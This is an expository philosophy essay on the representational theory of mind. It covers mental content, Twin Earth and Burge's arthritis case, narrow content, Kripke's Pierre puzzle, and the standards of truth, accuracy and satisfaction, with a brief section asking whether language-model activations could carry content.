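# The Representational Theory of Mind: Judging Mental and Machine States by Truth, Accuracy and Consistency

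## What the representational theory of mind claims

The representational theory of mind is the view that mental states such as beliefs, desires and perceptions are relations to inner representations, which are items in the mind or brain that stand for things and have content. Content is what a state represents, for example that it is raining. On this view, someone who believes that it is raining has an inner item with that content, and the item functions as a belief in that person's thinking and action. Most philosophers of mind probably accept most of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Much of cognitive science relies on it to explain how people and animals see, remember and plan.

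A state with content can be judged for truth, consistency, appropriateness or accuracy, which would make no sense for a kidney stone. Philosophers call such states intentional, a technical term that means only that they are about something and has nothing special to do with intending. David Pitt gives several examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*. The belief that Elvis is dead is true. The thought that cousins are not related is inconsistent, because being someone's cousin is a way of being related to them. The desire to eat the moon is inappropriate, though Pitt does not say whether this is because nobody could do it or because the moon is not food. He also gives an example of accurate perception, in which a ripe strawberry looks red. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives an example of inaccurate perception, in which a white wall looks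 red because a hidden red bulb is lighting it.

### Three claims

According to the theory, intentional states are relations to inner representations. The idea reworks an older one. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the founders of analytic philosophy, treated a belief as a relation between a thinker and a proposition, where a proposition is what someone says or thinks and can be true or false. Frege took propositions to be abstract objects outside space and time, which left it obscure how anybody gets hold of one. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to shape the modern theory, put something physical in the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives his formula of 1987, which comes to this. Take an organism, an attitude such as belief, and a proposition P. There is then a relation R and a mental representation M such that

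- M means that P, and
- the organism has that attitude towards P if and only if it bears R to M.

For belief, R is whatever role a representation must play to count as believed. For example, the thinker must be able to draw inferences from it and rely on it when making plans. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such a representation is in the "belief box".

The theory also claims that mental states get their aboutness from the content of the representations they involve. A belief is about Elvis because its representation refers to Elvis, and it is true because that representation represents things as they are. This leaves unexplained how the representation gets its content. Words in a public language may mean what they do because people use them to express thoughts, but if an inner representation got its meaning from a further thought in the same way, that thought's meaning would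 also need explaining, and so on without end. The theory therefore needs a separate account of content, and the main candidates appeal to a representation's causes, its biological function or its role among other representations.

The remaining claim is that thinking is a sequence of such states. Someone who thinks that it will rain, then that the match is off if it rains, and then that the match is off has gone through three states with related contents. Imagining the moon rising over a mountain involves having a series of mental images of the moon. Three thoughts could occur in a given order by accident, so the version of the claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* requires the sequence to be causal.

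Some people accept only some of these claims. A psychologist might think that perception involves representations but deny that thought does. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recommend using "representational theory of mind" only for the view that mental representations exist, although Fodor used it for something stronger. None of the three claims requires inner representations to resemble sentences. The language of thought hypothesis adds that requirement, but some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps, on which moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else at once.

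### Attitude, content and vehicle

A farmer may believe that it will rain, want it to rain because the ground is dry, and fear that it will rain because cut hay is lying in the field. All three states have the same content, that it will rain, but the farmer takes a different attitude towards it in each. Philosophers call believing, wanting, fearing and similar stances propositional attitudes. The content determines what has to happen in the world, and the attitude determines how that affects the state, so rain would make the belief true, satisfy the desire and bear out the fear.

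The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. In a person, it might be a pattern of firing across a population of neurons. Different vehicles can carry the same content. PhilPapers' *varieties of representation* gives the example of a mercury thermometer and a digital one, which can represent the same temperature. A vehicle's own properties are also distinct from those of what it represents, so a thought that snow is cold is not itself cold. A neural pattern has a location, a strength and a duration, but it can be true or false only because of its content, if it has any.

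That "if" is part of the standard use of the word "vehicle". Martínez explains that researchers talk of vehicles when they want to discuss an inner item without taking a stand on what content it carries, or whether it carries any. This is convenient when discussing brains and closer to necessary when discussing computers, because an engineer can read a vehicle's exact numerical values and still have no idea what it represents.

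Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, sets out the usual argument that a single representation lies behind all three of the farmer's states. A person who can believe that it will rain can also hope it, doubt it or pretend it, and the same seems true of any other proposition the person can entertain. One stored representation that the mind can use in several ways would explain this pattern. The pattern would be surprising if every attitude to every proposition were a separate state with no part in common with the others, just as it would be surprising if a toy that can produce any combination of hat, nose and moustache contained thousands of finished figures and no loose parts.

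The argument is good, but it is an inference to the best explanation, and some accounts of belief do without the shared part. The philosopher David Lewis took the belief that it is raining to be whatever physical state has the right causes and effects, such as seeing the rain and fetching the umbrella. The hope that it is raining is then a state with different causes and effects, and Lewis's account does not require the two states to share a component. He can say what each state is, but he still needs another explanation of why the capacities for them occur together.

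### What computation adds

The computational theory of mind is the version of the representational theory on which mental processes are computations over representations. It adds a mechanism to explain how, if thinking is a causal sequence of states, one thought leads to another that makes sense in light of it. A computer shows how this can happen without an interpreter in the head to read the representations, who would need a mind of his own that would have to be explained in turn. In the idealised machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, each step depends only on which symbol the machine is scanning and which of a finite number of states the machine is in. The symbol's meaning plays no part, yet with well-chosen rules the steps lead from truths to truths. Fodor's relation R then becomes a computational role, so to believe that it will rain is to have a symbol with that content stored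 where the right processes can operate on it.

Michael Rescorla, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, says a complete model of this kind must describe the representations, the elementary operations on them, and the mechanical rules for applying those operations. He concedes that no well-confirmed theory yet explains how neural activity carries out such computations. Fodor came to make modest claims for the computational theory. Steven Horst's earlier entry in the encyclopedia, under the same title, quotes him in 2000, after a quarter-century of advocacy, as surprised that anyone could take the theory for "a very large part of the truth" about the mind.

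### Whole persons and their parts

Beliefs and desires belong to whole persons. When John judges that the sun is bright, the judgement is his, not that of a region of his brain. But vision scientists also talk about representations inside a subsystem. They say that cells in V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input, represent edges, and the vision scientist David Marr built a theory around symbols for "zero-crossings", which mark where the brightness of an image changes abruptly. People don't ordinarily have beliefs about zero-crossings when they see a cat. Philosophers call states of the whole person personal, or person-level, and representations like those in V1 subpersonal.

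The distinction affects who, or what, is in error. If part of the visual system registers an edge where there is none, that representation is inaccurate, but the person may have made no mistake. In the white wall example, someone who knows about the hidden bulb correctly believes that the wall is white, while the parts of her visual system that deal with colour presumably still register red. It would be odd to say that she is contradicting herself.

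Some philosophers reject the subpersonal half of the distinction. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, argue that verbs like "believes" apply only to whole persons and that scientists who apply them to parts of the brain are talking nonsense. Ryder reports that this argument has had little effect on psychology, since most researchers doubt that intuitions about ordinary language can outweigh a well-supported theory. That response seems right for edges in V1, because a theory that assigns accuracy conditions to cells there can be justified by its ability to explain what people see, even if "believes" applies only to whole persons.

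### From ideas to symbols

Aristotle compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking the iron or gold. William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language around 1323, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but that version of the theory disappeared in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Early modern philosophers worked with "ideas", which they tended to compare to pictures. René Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives him about everything, which raised the possibility of a mind whose many representations are all wrong.

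Pictures turned out to be a poor model for thought in general. The neatest objection Pitt collects is Nelson Goodman's, that representation, unlike resemblance, runs in only one direction. A sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she does not represent it.

The computational strand also goes back to the seventeenth century. Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking might break down into simple operations that a suitable physical mechanism could perform, as Colombo (2026) recounts in *Computational Theory of Mind*. The idea could not be developed until Turing supplied the mathematics and engineers completed the first general-purpose electronic computer in 1945. Hilary Putnam brought it into philosophy in the 1960s, and in *The Language of Thought* (1975) Fodor joined it to the old notion of a mental language. He argued that the best available theories of decision-making,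 perception and language processing all posited computation over representations, so anyone who accepted the theories should accept the representations too. He called this "the only game in town". By the end of the 1980s it had a rival, because researchers had begun to model the mind with neural networks, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now describes the language of thought as a "working hypothesis" with many competitors.

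### Language models

Neural networks are also what language models are made of. A language model is a network that engineers have trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made the type famous. A neural network consists of nodes, each of which holds a number. In the basic design, a node multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the total:

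a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and a is the number that the node passes on. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs move closer to the desired ones. A layer is a group of nodes that takes in numbers from the layer before and passes its own numbers to the layer after. Language models add further operations, but their layers still pass numbers to one another. In work on language models, an activation is the whole list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. For example, if the input is a sentence about Paris, every layer produces such a list.

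An activation is thus a candidate vehicle. Anyone with access to the model can record the activation's values, but recording them doesn't show whether they have content, or at what level. An activation might represent something in the way that a cell in V1 represents an edge, even if the model as a whole believed nothing.

Whether such a list of numbers could be wrong about Paris depends on three questions. The first is what truth, accuracy, satisfaction and consistency each require, and which states they suit. The second is what makes a state subject to any of these standards. Carrying information cannot be enough. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but if a run of droughts leaves too few rings, the person who counts them makes the mistake, not the tree. The third is whether anything inside a machine meets the condition that tree rings fail, which nobody can settle without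 examining the machines.

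## How mental states are told apart by their content

A belief can be true or false only if it has a definite content. On Frege and Russell's view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galileo expressed the same belief by saying "La terra si muove" as an English speaker does by saying "The earth moves". That belief is true if and only if the earth moves, whichever sentence is used to express it.

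Whether two beliefs conflict also depends on their contents. A woman in Oslo who thinks "It is raining here" does not disagree with a man in Cairo who thinks "It is not raining here", although one sentence looks like the negation of the other. They would disagree if both were thinking about Oslo.

Judging beliefs requires a rule for when two states have the same content. Philosophers have mostly defended two rules. One identifies content by reference, so two beliefs have the same content if they attribute the same properties to the same things. The other identifies it by mode of presentation, the way the thinker thinks of those things, so two such beliefs can still differ in content. The two rules usually give the same answer, and most of what philosophers know about the difference comes from unusual cases in which they don't.

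### One planet, two names

The ancient Greeks called the bright object in the western sky after sunset Hesperus and the one in the eastern sky before dawn Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. Somebody who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is a planet and deny that Phosphorus is one, without being stupid or confused.

Frege used two names for Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus, to argue that there is more to content than reference. It is trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took astronomy to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If each name contributed only the planet to a thought, these would be the same thought. Frege concluded that each name also has a sense, which contains a mode of presentation. According to the theory's test, which Boghossian describes in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, two senses a and b are the same if and only if a rational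 person would never accept that a is F while rejecting that b is F. A rational person who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus could accept something about one and reject it about the other, so the names have different senses.

The opposing view is Millianism, named after John Stuart Mill. Foster's *A Puzzle about Kripke's Puzzle* quotes the version that the philosopher Nathan Salmon defends, on which an ordinary name contributes only its bearer to a sentence's content. A Millian has to explain the astronomers' discovery some other way, for example as a discovery about how people had been grasping a content they already believed.

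### Twin Earth

Frege's case leaves open what fixes a thinker's reference. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued against the natural answer, that something in the thinker's mind does. He challenged two assumptions that he thought nobody had questioned: that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. By a psychological state he meant one that doesn't require anything besides the thinker to exist. Being jealous of someone would not qualify, because it requires a rival to exist.

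Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long, complicated formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody could tell the two apart at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth.

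1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are alike in every intrinsic respect, meaning every respect that doesn't depend on their surroundings.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. If the meaning of a word determines its extension, then the two men's words differ in meaning.
4. So a speaker's intrinsic properties do not determine what his words mean.

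Putnam argued that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" He was writing about words, but other philosophers, Tyler Burge among them, extended the argument to thoughts, and Putnam himself later accepted the extension, according to the New Statesman (2025). Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or heard of water, so he has no beliefs about it. The belief that plays the same part in his life is about XYZ, the liquid that takes the place of water on his planet.

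The first premise has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate. Two other versions of Putnam's argument easily avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum". The other needs hardly any science fiction. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same, yet he refers to elms when he says "elm". He can do so because he relies on other people who know the difference, which he calls the division of linguistic labour.

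The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A sceptic could say that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain, so it was true of both H₂O and XYZ. Putnam replies that people who point at a glass and call its contents water mean to pick out whatever is the same liquid as that, and finding out what counts as the same liquid can take any amount of research. An Englishman of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that later chemists could correct. This seems to be how people treat such words. It also makes the result depend on luck, because if Earth's lakes had turned out to contain a mixture of H₂O and XYZ, "water" would have applied to both. Putnam was later less strict about the word itself. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he holds that whether a translator should treat the Twin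 Earth word as the same as ours depends on the purpose of the translation.

Content externalism is the view that contents depend in part on the outside world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* contrasts it with internalism, the view that contents depend only on properties of the thinker's body, such as those of the brain. Theories that explain content by a state's causes or biological function tend to be externalist. If externalism is right, two people's thoughts can differ in truth even when no examination of their brains could show whose is true. Suppose that Lake Superior were full of XYZ, and that Oscar and his twin each had the thought he expresses by "Lake Superior is full of water". Twin Oscar would be right and Oscar would be wrong.

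### Arthritis in the thigh

Water is a natural substance with a hidden structure, and Putnam's argument might apply only to things of that kind. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, used a three-step argument to show that it applies much more widely. The first step describes a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it in his wrists for years and that liver cancer is worse. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

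Burge then imagines that the man's whole physical history and private experience are the same, down to the sounds he hears and makes, but that people around him use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, including ones in the thigh. In that community, Burge argues, the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anybody he learned the word from means arthritis by it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may be true. Burge gives similar examples about sofas and contracts, which have no hidden chemistry.

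Gabriel Segal, an internalist, thinks that the patient doesn't have the concept of arthritis, because arthritis just is inflammation of the joints and the patient believes he can have it in his thigh. On Segal's view, the patient has a concept of his own that he wrongly associates with the word. McKinsey also denies the usual conclusion from the case, that every attribution of content depends on the thinker's social environment. But Segal's reading fits badly with what the patient does next. If he had been using a private concept that covers thighs, the doctor's remark would not have contradicted him, and he could have replied that he meant something else. Instead he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis, which suggests that he had arthritis in mind.

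On this view, thoughts can still be in the head. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Foundations of Mind*, criticises Putnam's slogan on the grounds that contents are in the head, but what makes them the contents they are lies partly outside it. Similarly, a coin in someone's pocket is genuine because a mint struck it, and a forger's perfect copy would not be genuine.

### Narrow content

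Many internalists accept the verdicts on Oscar and the patient but think that they leave something out. Oscar and his twin will both walk to the tap when thirsty, and it would be odd if psychology needed one explanation for Oscar and another for Twin Oscar. In 1987 Fodor turned this into an argument. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content. The power to cause things must be intrinsic to whatever has it. Ordinary content isn't intrinsic, as Twin Earth shows, so there must be another kind of content that duplicates always have in common. Philosophers call it narrow content, and call the ordinary sort wide or broad. (Stephen Stich concluded from similar premises that psychology should do without content.)

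Burge rejected the claim about causal powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, he pointed out that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A biologist would distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could swap them. By 1995, Fodor himself no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

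The best-known account of what narrow content might be treats it as a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes a context and returns a broad content. If n is the narrow content that Oscar and his twin have in common when they think "water is wet", then

n(Earth) = that H₂O is wet
n(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

The context has to include where the thinker acquired the concept as well as where he is now. If a spaceship carried Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his thoughts about water would still be about H₂O in the morning, and he would mistake the liquid in the taps for it.

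This definition creates a problem for judging whether thoughts are true. Someone who knows only the narrow content of "Lake Superior is full of water", and that the lake is full of XYZ, cannot tell whether the thought is true. Fodor also conceded that narrow contents cannot be expressed, since any English words used to state one would have broad contents. Almost any function from contexts to contents also fits the definition, including many that no human mind could have.

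One repair restores truth conditions. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "That beaker contains water". Each row below gives a context he might be in and the conditions under which the resulting broad content would be true.

| Context | Beaker holds XYZ | Beaker holds H₂O | Beaker holds sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learned "water" from XYZ; the beaker holds XYZ | **True** | False | False |
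| He learned "water" from H₂O; the beaker holds H₂O | False | **True** | False |
| He learned "water" from H₂O; the beaker holds sulphuric acid | False | True | **False** |

The values in bold show whether Oscar's thought is true in the context in which he has it. Together they make up what the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls a diagonal proposition, roughly that the beaker holds whatever liquid the thinker's "water" thoughts come from. Oscar and his twin can both know this without knowing any chemistry.

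But as Ned Block and Stalnaker pointed out, filling in such a table requires deciding what counts as Oscar having the same thought in a different context. If having the same inner symbol is enough, then in some contexts that symbol will mean that dogs have fur, and the diagonal will count the thought as true there because dogs have fur. If the symbol must keep its broad content, the table excludes Twin Oscar. If it must keep its narrow content, the method presupposes the narrow content it is meant to identify. David Chalmers avoids the problem by asking which hypotheses about the actual world would, if accepted, lead the thinker by reasoning alone to accept the thought. This requires a vocabulary for describing worlds that is immune to Twin Earth cases, and it is doubtful that one exists.

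Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raised a more general difficulty in 2018. They imagine a man with a perfectly symmetrical brain who has two matching thoughts at once, one in each hemisphere, and would express both as "Kit is human". The thought in the left hemisphere is about a person to his left, and the thought in the right hemisphere is about a wax figure to his right. Since the two thoughts are exactly alike from within, a theory of narrow content has to give them the same content. They also belong to the same man, at the same time, in the same world, but one is true and the other is false. Some defenders reply that the hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. Others, following Chalmers, let internal content depend on which thought it belongs to, so that exact duplicates can differ in content. The second reply may well save a kind of internalism, but narrow content would then no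 longer be what Oscar and his twin must have in common.

### Pierre and London

Narrow content, or modes of presentation generally, may be more promising for judging whether someone is rational. Saul Kripke's 1979 example is the standard test. Pierre grows up in France, sees attractive pictures of London, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a shabby part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He then says, just as sincerely, "London is not pretty". He doesn't know that Londres and London are the same city.

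Kripke needs two principles to turn this into a puzzle. The disquotation principle holds that someone who understands a sentence and sincerely assents to it believes what it says. The translation principle holds that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is too. Pierre's French remark makes "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" true, so by translation he believes that London is pretty. His English remark shows that he believes that London is not pretty. Sider's *Kripke* gives a stronger version of the puzzle. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", and if that shows that he doesn't believe it, then he both does and does not believe that London is pretty, which makes our description of his beliefs contradictory as well as the beliefs themselves.

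Kripke's puzzle doesn't depend on swapping one name for another, as the puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus does. Nagasawa (2008) notes in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle* that translation isn't essential either, because Kripke has a second case with only one name. Peter hears the pianist Paderewski play and later sees the Polish prime minister Paderewski at a rally. He thinks no politician could be a great musician, so he wrongly assumes that they are two different men. McGinn argues in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that even names and belief are incidental to the puzzle, and suggests that Pierre could have formed his conflicting views by visiting different parts of the city on two occasions.

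If reference settles content, Pierre believes a proposition and its negation. According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, a popular response is to accept this, since people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. But most people who contradict themselves could find the mistake by thinking harder. Pierre might never find his, however good he is at logic, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Telling beliefs apart only by what they refer to also makes it hard to explain his behaviour, since he might save up for a holiday in Londres while longing to leave London.

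If modes of presentation settle content, Pierre's beliefs about London are not contradictory in form. Boghossian calls two thoughts inconsistent if they could not both be true, and contradictory if, in addition, one is the other with a negation attached. "Water boils at 100 degrees" and "H₂O does not boil at 100 degrees" are inconsistent, but someone who knows no chemistry can rationally accept both. Pierre is in the same position. His two beliefs could not both be true, whether or not modes of presentation settle content. The two views differ over whether his mistake is one of logic or of geography, and geography is surely the better answer.

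Telling beliefs apart by mode of presentation can divide them too finely, though. A chemist and Oscar both believe that water is wet, but they think of water so differently that a fine enough rule would give them different beliefs. Under such a rule, people would hardly ever agree or disagree about anything. It is more sensible to count beliefs by reference when asking whether a belief is true or whether two people disagree, and by mode of presentation when asking whether one person is being reasonable. Using two sorts of content in this way doesn't show that the sort relevant to reason is narrow. Stalnaker accepts that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, but thinks that this description depends on causes and community as much as any other.

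Boghossian describes the case of Paul, whose French nanny brings him up in such seclusion that he has never seen a cat, though he has learned the word "chat" and believes that all chats have tails. On a visit to English cousins, he meets a tailless Manx cat and comes to believe that not all cats have tails. If Paul's community fixes which concept he expresses by "chat", as Burge's view implies, then both beliefs contain the concept *cat*, though Paul doesn't know it. The beliefs then contradict each other in form, even though a concept is taken here to be more than what it refers to.

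### Can a thinker tell whether her reasoning is valid?

Boghossian thinks cases like Paul's threaten the ordinary idea of rationality, which says that a rational person may believe many falsehoods because she lacks information, but can avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflecting on what she thinks. This requires content to be transparent to her, meaning that she can tell by introspection whether two of her current thoughts use the same concept. Paul and Pierre fail to notice that they are using the same concept twice, whereas the person in Boghossian's best-known case fails to notice that he is using two different ones. That case depends on what Burge called slow switching.

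Suppose that someone moves Peter, an opera fan, from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge and leaves him there for years. Externalists generally hold that his words gradually come to refer to things in his new surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* then has him reason as follows:

- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
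- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

Peter's first premise comes from a memory of Pavarotti on Earth, while his second is about Twin Pavarotti, whose concert he has just attended. The argument equivocates, like one that uses "bank" to mean a river bank in one premise and a savings bank in the next, but it will look valid to Peter however carefully he reflects.

People can also mix concepts this way on Earth. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) gives the example of "billion", which traditionally meant a million million in Britain and a thousand million in the United States. Someone who picked up beliefs in both countries, deferring to local usage each time, could combine them in an argument that fails because the two meanings differ by a factor of a thousand. If Burge is right that a community's usage helps determine the content of its members' thoughts, Boghossian says,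 people must be mixing concepts like this all the time.

He presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

Some externalists deny that Peter commits a fallacy. Michael Tye once argued that new concepts replace old ones, so that after long enough on Twin Earth "Pavarotti" refers to Twin Pavarotti in both premises. Peter's reasoning is then valid, and his mistake is a false memory. Burge thinks that Peter keeps both concepts, but that memory keeps the reference the same while he reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* calls these the replacement and addition views. The drawback of the replacement view is that a good memory, caused in the normal way by seeing Pavarotti, becomes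 a false memory of someone else just because Peter has moved.

Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria deny that Peter is rational. They say he is unlucky, and compare rationality to morality, where on some views luck affects how well a person does. Their position is consistent, but it removes much of the point of calling someone irrational, which is to distinguish mishandling information from lacking it.

In later work, Mark Sainsbury and Tye give up the claim that reflection is enough. They think Peter is rational because it is reasonable for him to treat the two uses of the name as the same. Boghossian replies that if treating them as the same is a further belief about his own concepts, that belief must be rational too, and a regress begins. If it is only a disposition to reason in a certain way, it excuses too much. His example is a television pundit who said that he had once been on welfare and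 food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit was disposed to reason as though he had not contradicted himself, but he plainly wasn't justified.

Boghossian thinks we can't assume that the pundit already had the information that would have exposed his mistake and Peter did not. That assumes a difference between one's own concepts can be hidden from reflection, which is the point in dispute. Externalists may have to accept that it can. De Sá Pereira does so openly, and holds that a reasoner can be blind to the reasoning he is performing.

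Narrow content can show that Peter reasons well, but it does not guarantee that true beliefs will lead him to true ones. If his two uses of "Pavarotti" have the same narrow content, his argument has a valid form at that level, and he is right to trust it. Both of his premises are also true, since Pavarotti did swim in Lake Taupo and the singer Peter heard yesterday is the man he now calls Pavarotti. But his conclusion is false, because that singer is Twin Pavarotti, who has never been near the lake.

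## Truth, accuracy and satisfaction as standards for different states

Different kinds of state have to meet different standards. If a farmer wants rain and believes it will come, a dry day makes his belief mistaken but not his desire.

A state's correctness condition is how things must be for the state to be true, accurate or satisfied. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the belief that *a* is F is true if and only if *a* is F, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. A desire can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied. Rain satisfies a farmer's desire for it even while he sleeps, and someone who gets the job she wanted and hates it has still got what she wanted. Intentions have a further condition. In his influential book *Intentionality* (1983), the American philosopher John Searle held that an intention must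 itself bring about what the person intends. If a man intends to lift his arm and a physiotherapist lifts it for him, he has not carried out his intention.

| State | Standard | Example | What meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Truth | Believing that it is raining | It is raining |
| Perceptual experience | Accuracy | Seeing a blue ball to the left | A ball is there, and it is blue |
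| Credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) | Accuracy | A credence of 0.8 in rain | Nothing meets it fully, but rain comes closer than no rain |
| Desire | Satisfaction | Wanting rain | It rains |
| Intention | Satisfaction | Intending to shut the window | The person shuts it because she intended to |
| Supposition | None | Supposing that it will rain | Nothing, since the state cannot be wrong |

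### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain the difference between belief and desire by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world (mind-to-world), whereas the world is supposed to match a desire (world-to-mind). The idea comes from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), though she did not use the term. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he changes the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. A shopper who has bought margarine instead of butter can't correct the mistake by crossing out "butter" on his list.

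Frost (2012) bases a theory of intentional action on Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in performance, like the shopper's, and mistakes in judgement, like the detective's. Searle turned the example into a general scheme. According to a review of his book, *Intentionality* (1984), a state's content determines its conditions of satisfaction, and its psychological mode (his term for the attitude) determines its direction of fit. Searle uses "satisfied" for beliefs too. According to *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a University of Western Ontario summary for students, a belief is satisfied if it is true.

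"Supposed to match" is harder to explain. If the day stays dry, the belief that it will rain and the desire for rain both fail to match the weather. Searle says that the belief is at fault in the first case and the world in the second, but that is a metaphor. Susanna Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, thinks the best literal reading is a norm that people should adjust their beliefs to fit the evidence, not rig the evidence to fit their beliefs. She adds that this reading does not cover perception, because people do not have evidence for their experiences as they do for their beliefs.

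In 1987, Michael Smith proposed a causal reading of direction of fit, on which a belief that p tends to go away when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to last and to lead the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject this whole approach, and counterexamples to Smith's version are easy to find. A mother may go on believing that her son is innocent after watching a film of him committing the theft. An applicant may stop wanting a job the moment she hears that it has gone to someone else. The mother still has a belief and the applicant did have a desire, though neither state behaves as Smith describes. "Direction of fit" is a good name for the difference between the shopper and the detective, but it probably doesn't explain that difference.

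### Suppositions and fancies

We can assess both a belief and its content, and if one is false, so is the other. But Siegel points out that when someone hopes that winter will end soon, the hope itself cannot be false, even if its content is.

Supposition looks more like belief, because someone who supposes that it will not rain tomorrow represents tomorrow as dry, but without being committed to the truth of that representation. A mathematician who wants to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it is rational. She would be making a mistake if she believed this, but she is reasoning well when she supposes it, even though she knows it could not be true.

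An inaccurate mental image may or may not be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an image of George Washington with dreadlocks as an example of an inaccurate one. A cartoonist who pictures him that way for a joke has made no mistake, but a pupil who has the same image while trying to remember what Washington looked like has made one, because she takes the image to show how he looked. A state with false content is an error only when being in that state involves some commitment to the content. Believing plainly involves such a commitment, but philosophers disagree about whether seeing does.

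### A map, an illusion and a credence

Truth is all or nothing, while accuracy comes in degrees. Siegel accounts for the degrees by dividing an experience's content into parts. Suppose someone seems to see a red cube in front of her and a blue ball to the left, and everything is as it seems except that the ball is black. Her experience is accurate about the cube and about where the ball is, but inaccurate about the ball's colour. On this account, an experience is completely accurate if all of its contents are true and partly accurate if only some of them are. This can't explain every difference in degree, though. Two maps can both put a church in the wrong place, but one that is off by ten metres is far more accurate than one that is off by ten kilometres.

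Siegel takes accuracy to be freedom from error, so a map can leave things out and still be accurate. (She distinguishes accuracy from acuity, which is how much detail one can make out.) A map of the underground, for example, is not inaccurate for leaving out nearly every street. But readers rely on a street plan to show every street, so a blank between two rows of houses represents that there is no street there. If there is one, the plan contains an error. It is more useful to call the plan "accurate except for one street" than to call it false, because a plan of the wrong city would be false too.

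The Müller-Lyer illusion shows why perception needs a standard of its own. It consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Her belief that the lines are equal is true, but on the usual view her experience is accurate about their colour and inaccurate about their length.

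Some philosophers have tried to do without a separate standard by explaining experience in terms of belief. If seeing were just acquiring beliefs, someone who knew about the illusion would have to believe that the lines were unequal, and she doesn't. David Armstrong and George Pitcher held instead that an experience is a disposition to believe, which she could have even though she knows the lines are equal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a deaf person who has been told that music is playing next door. He is disposed to believe that music is playing, but he has no experience of hearing it.

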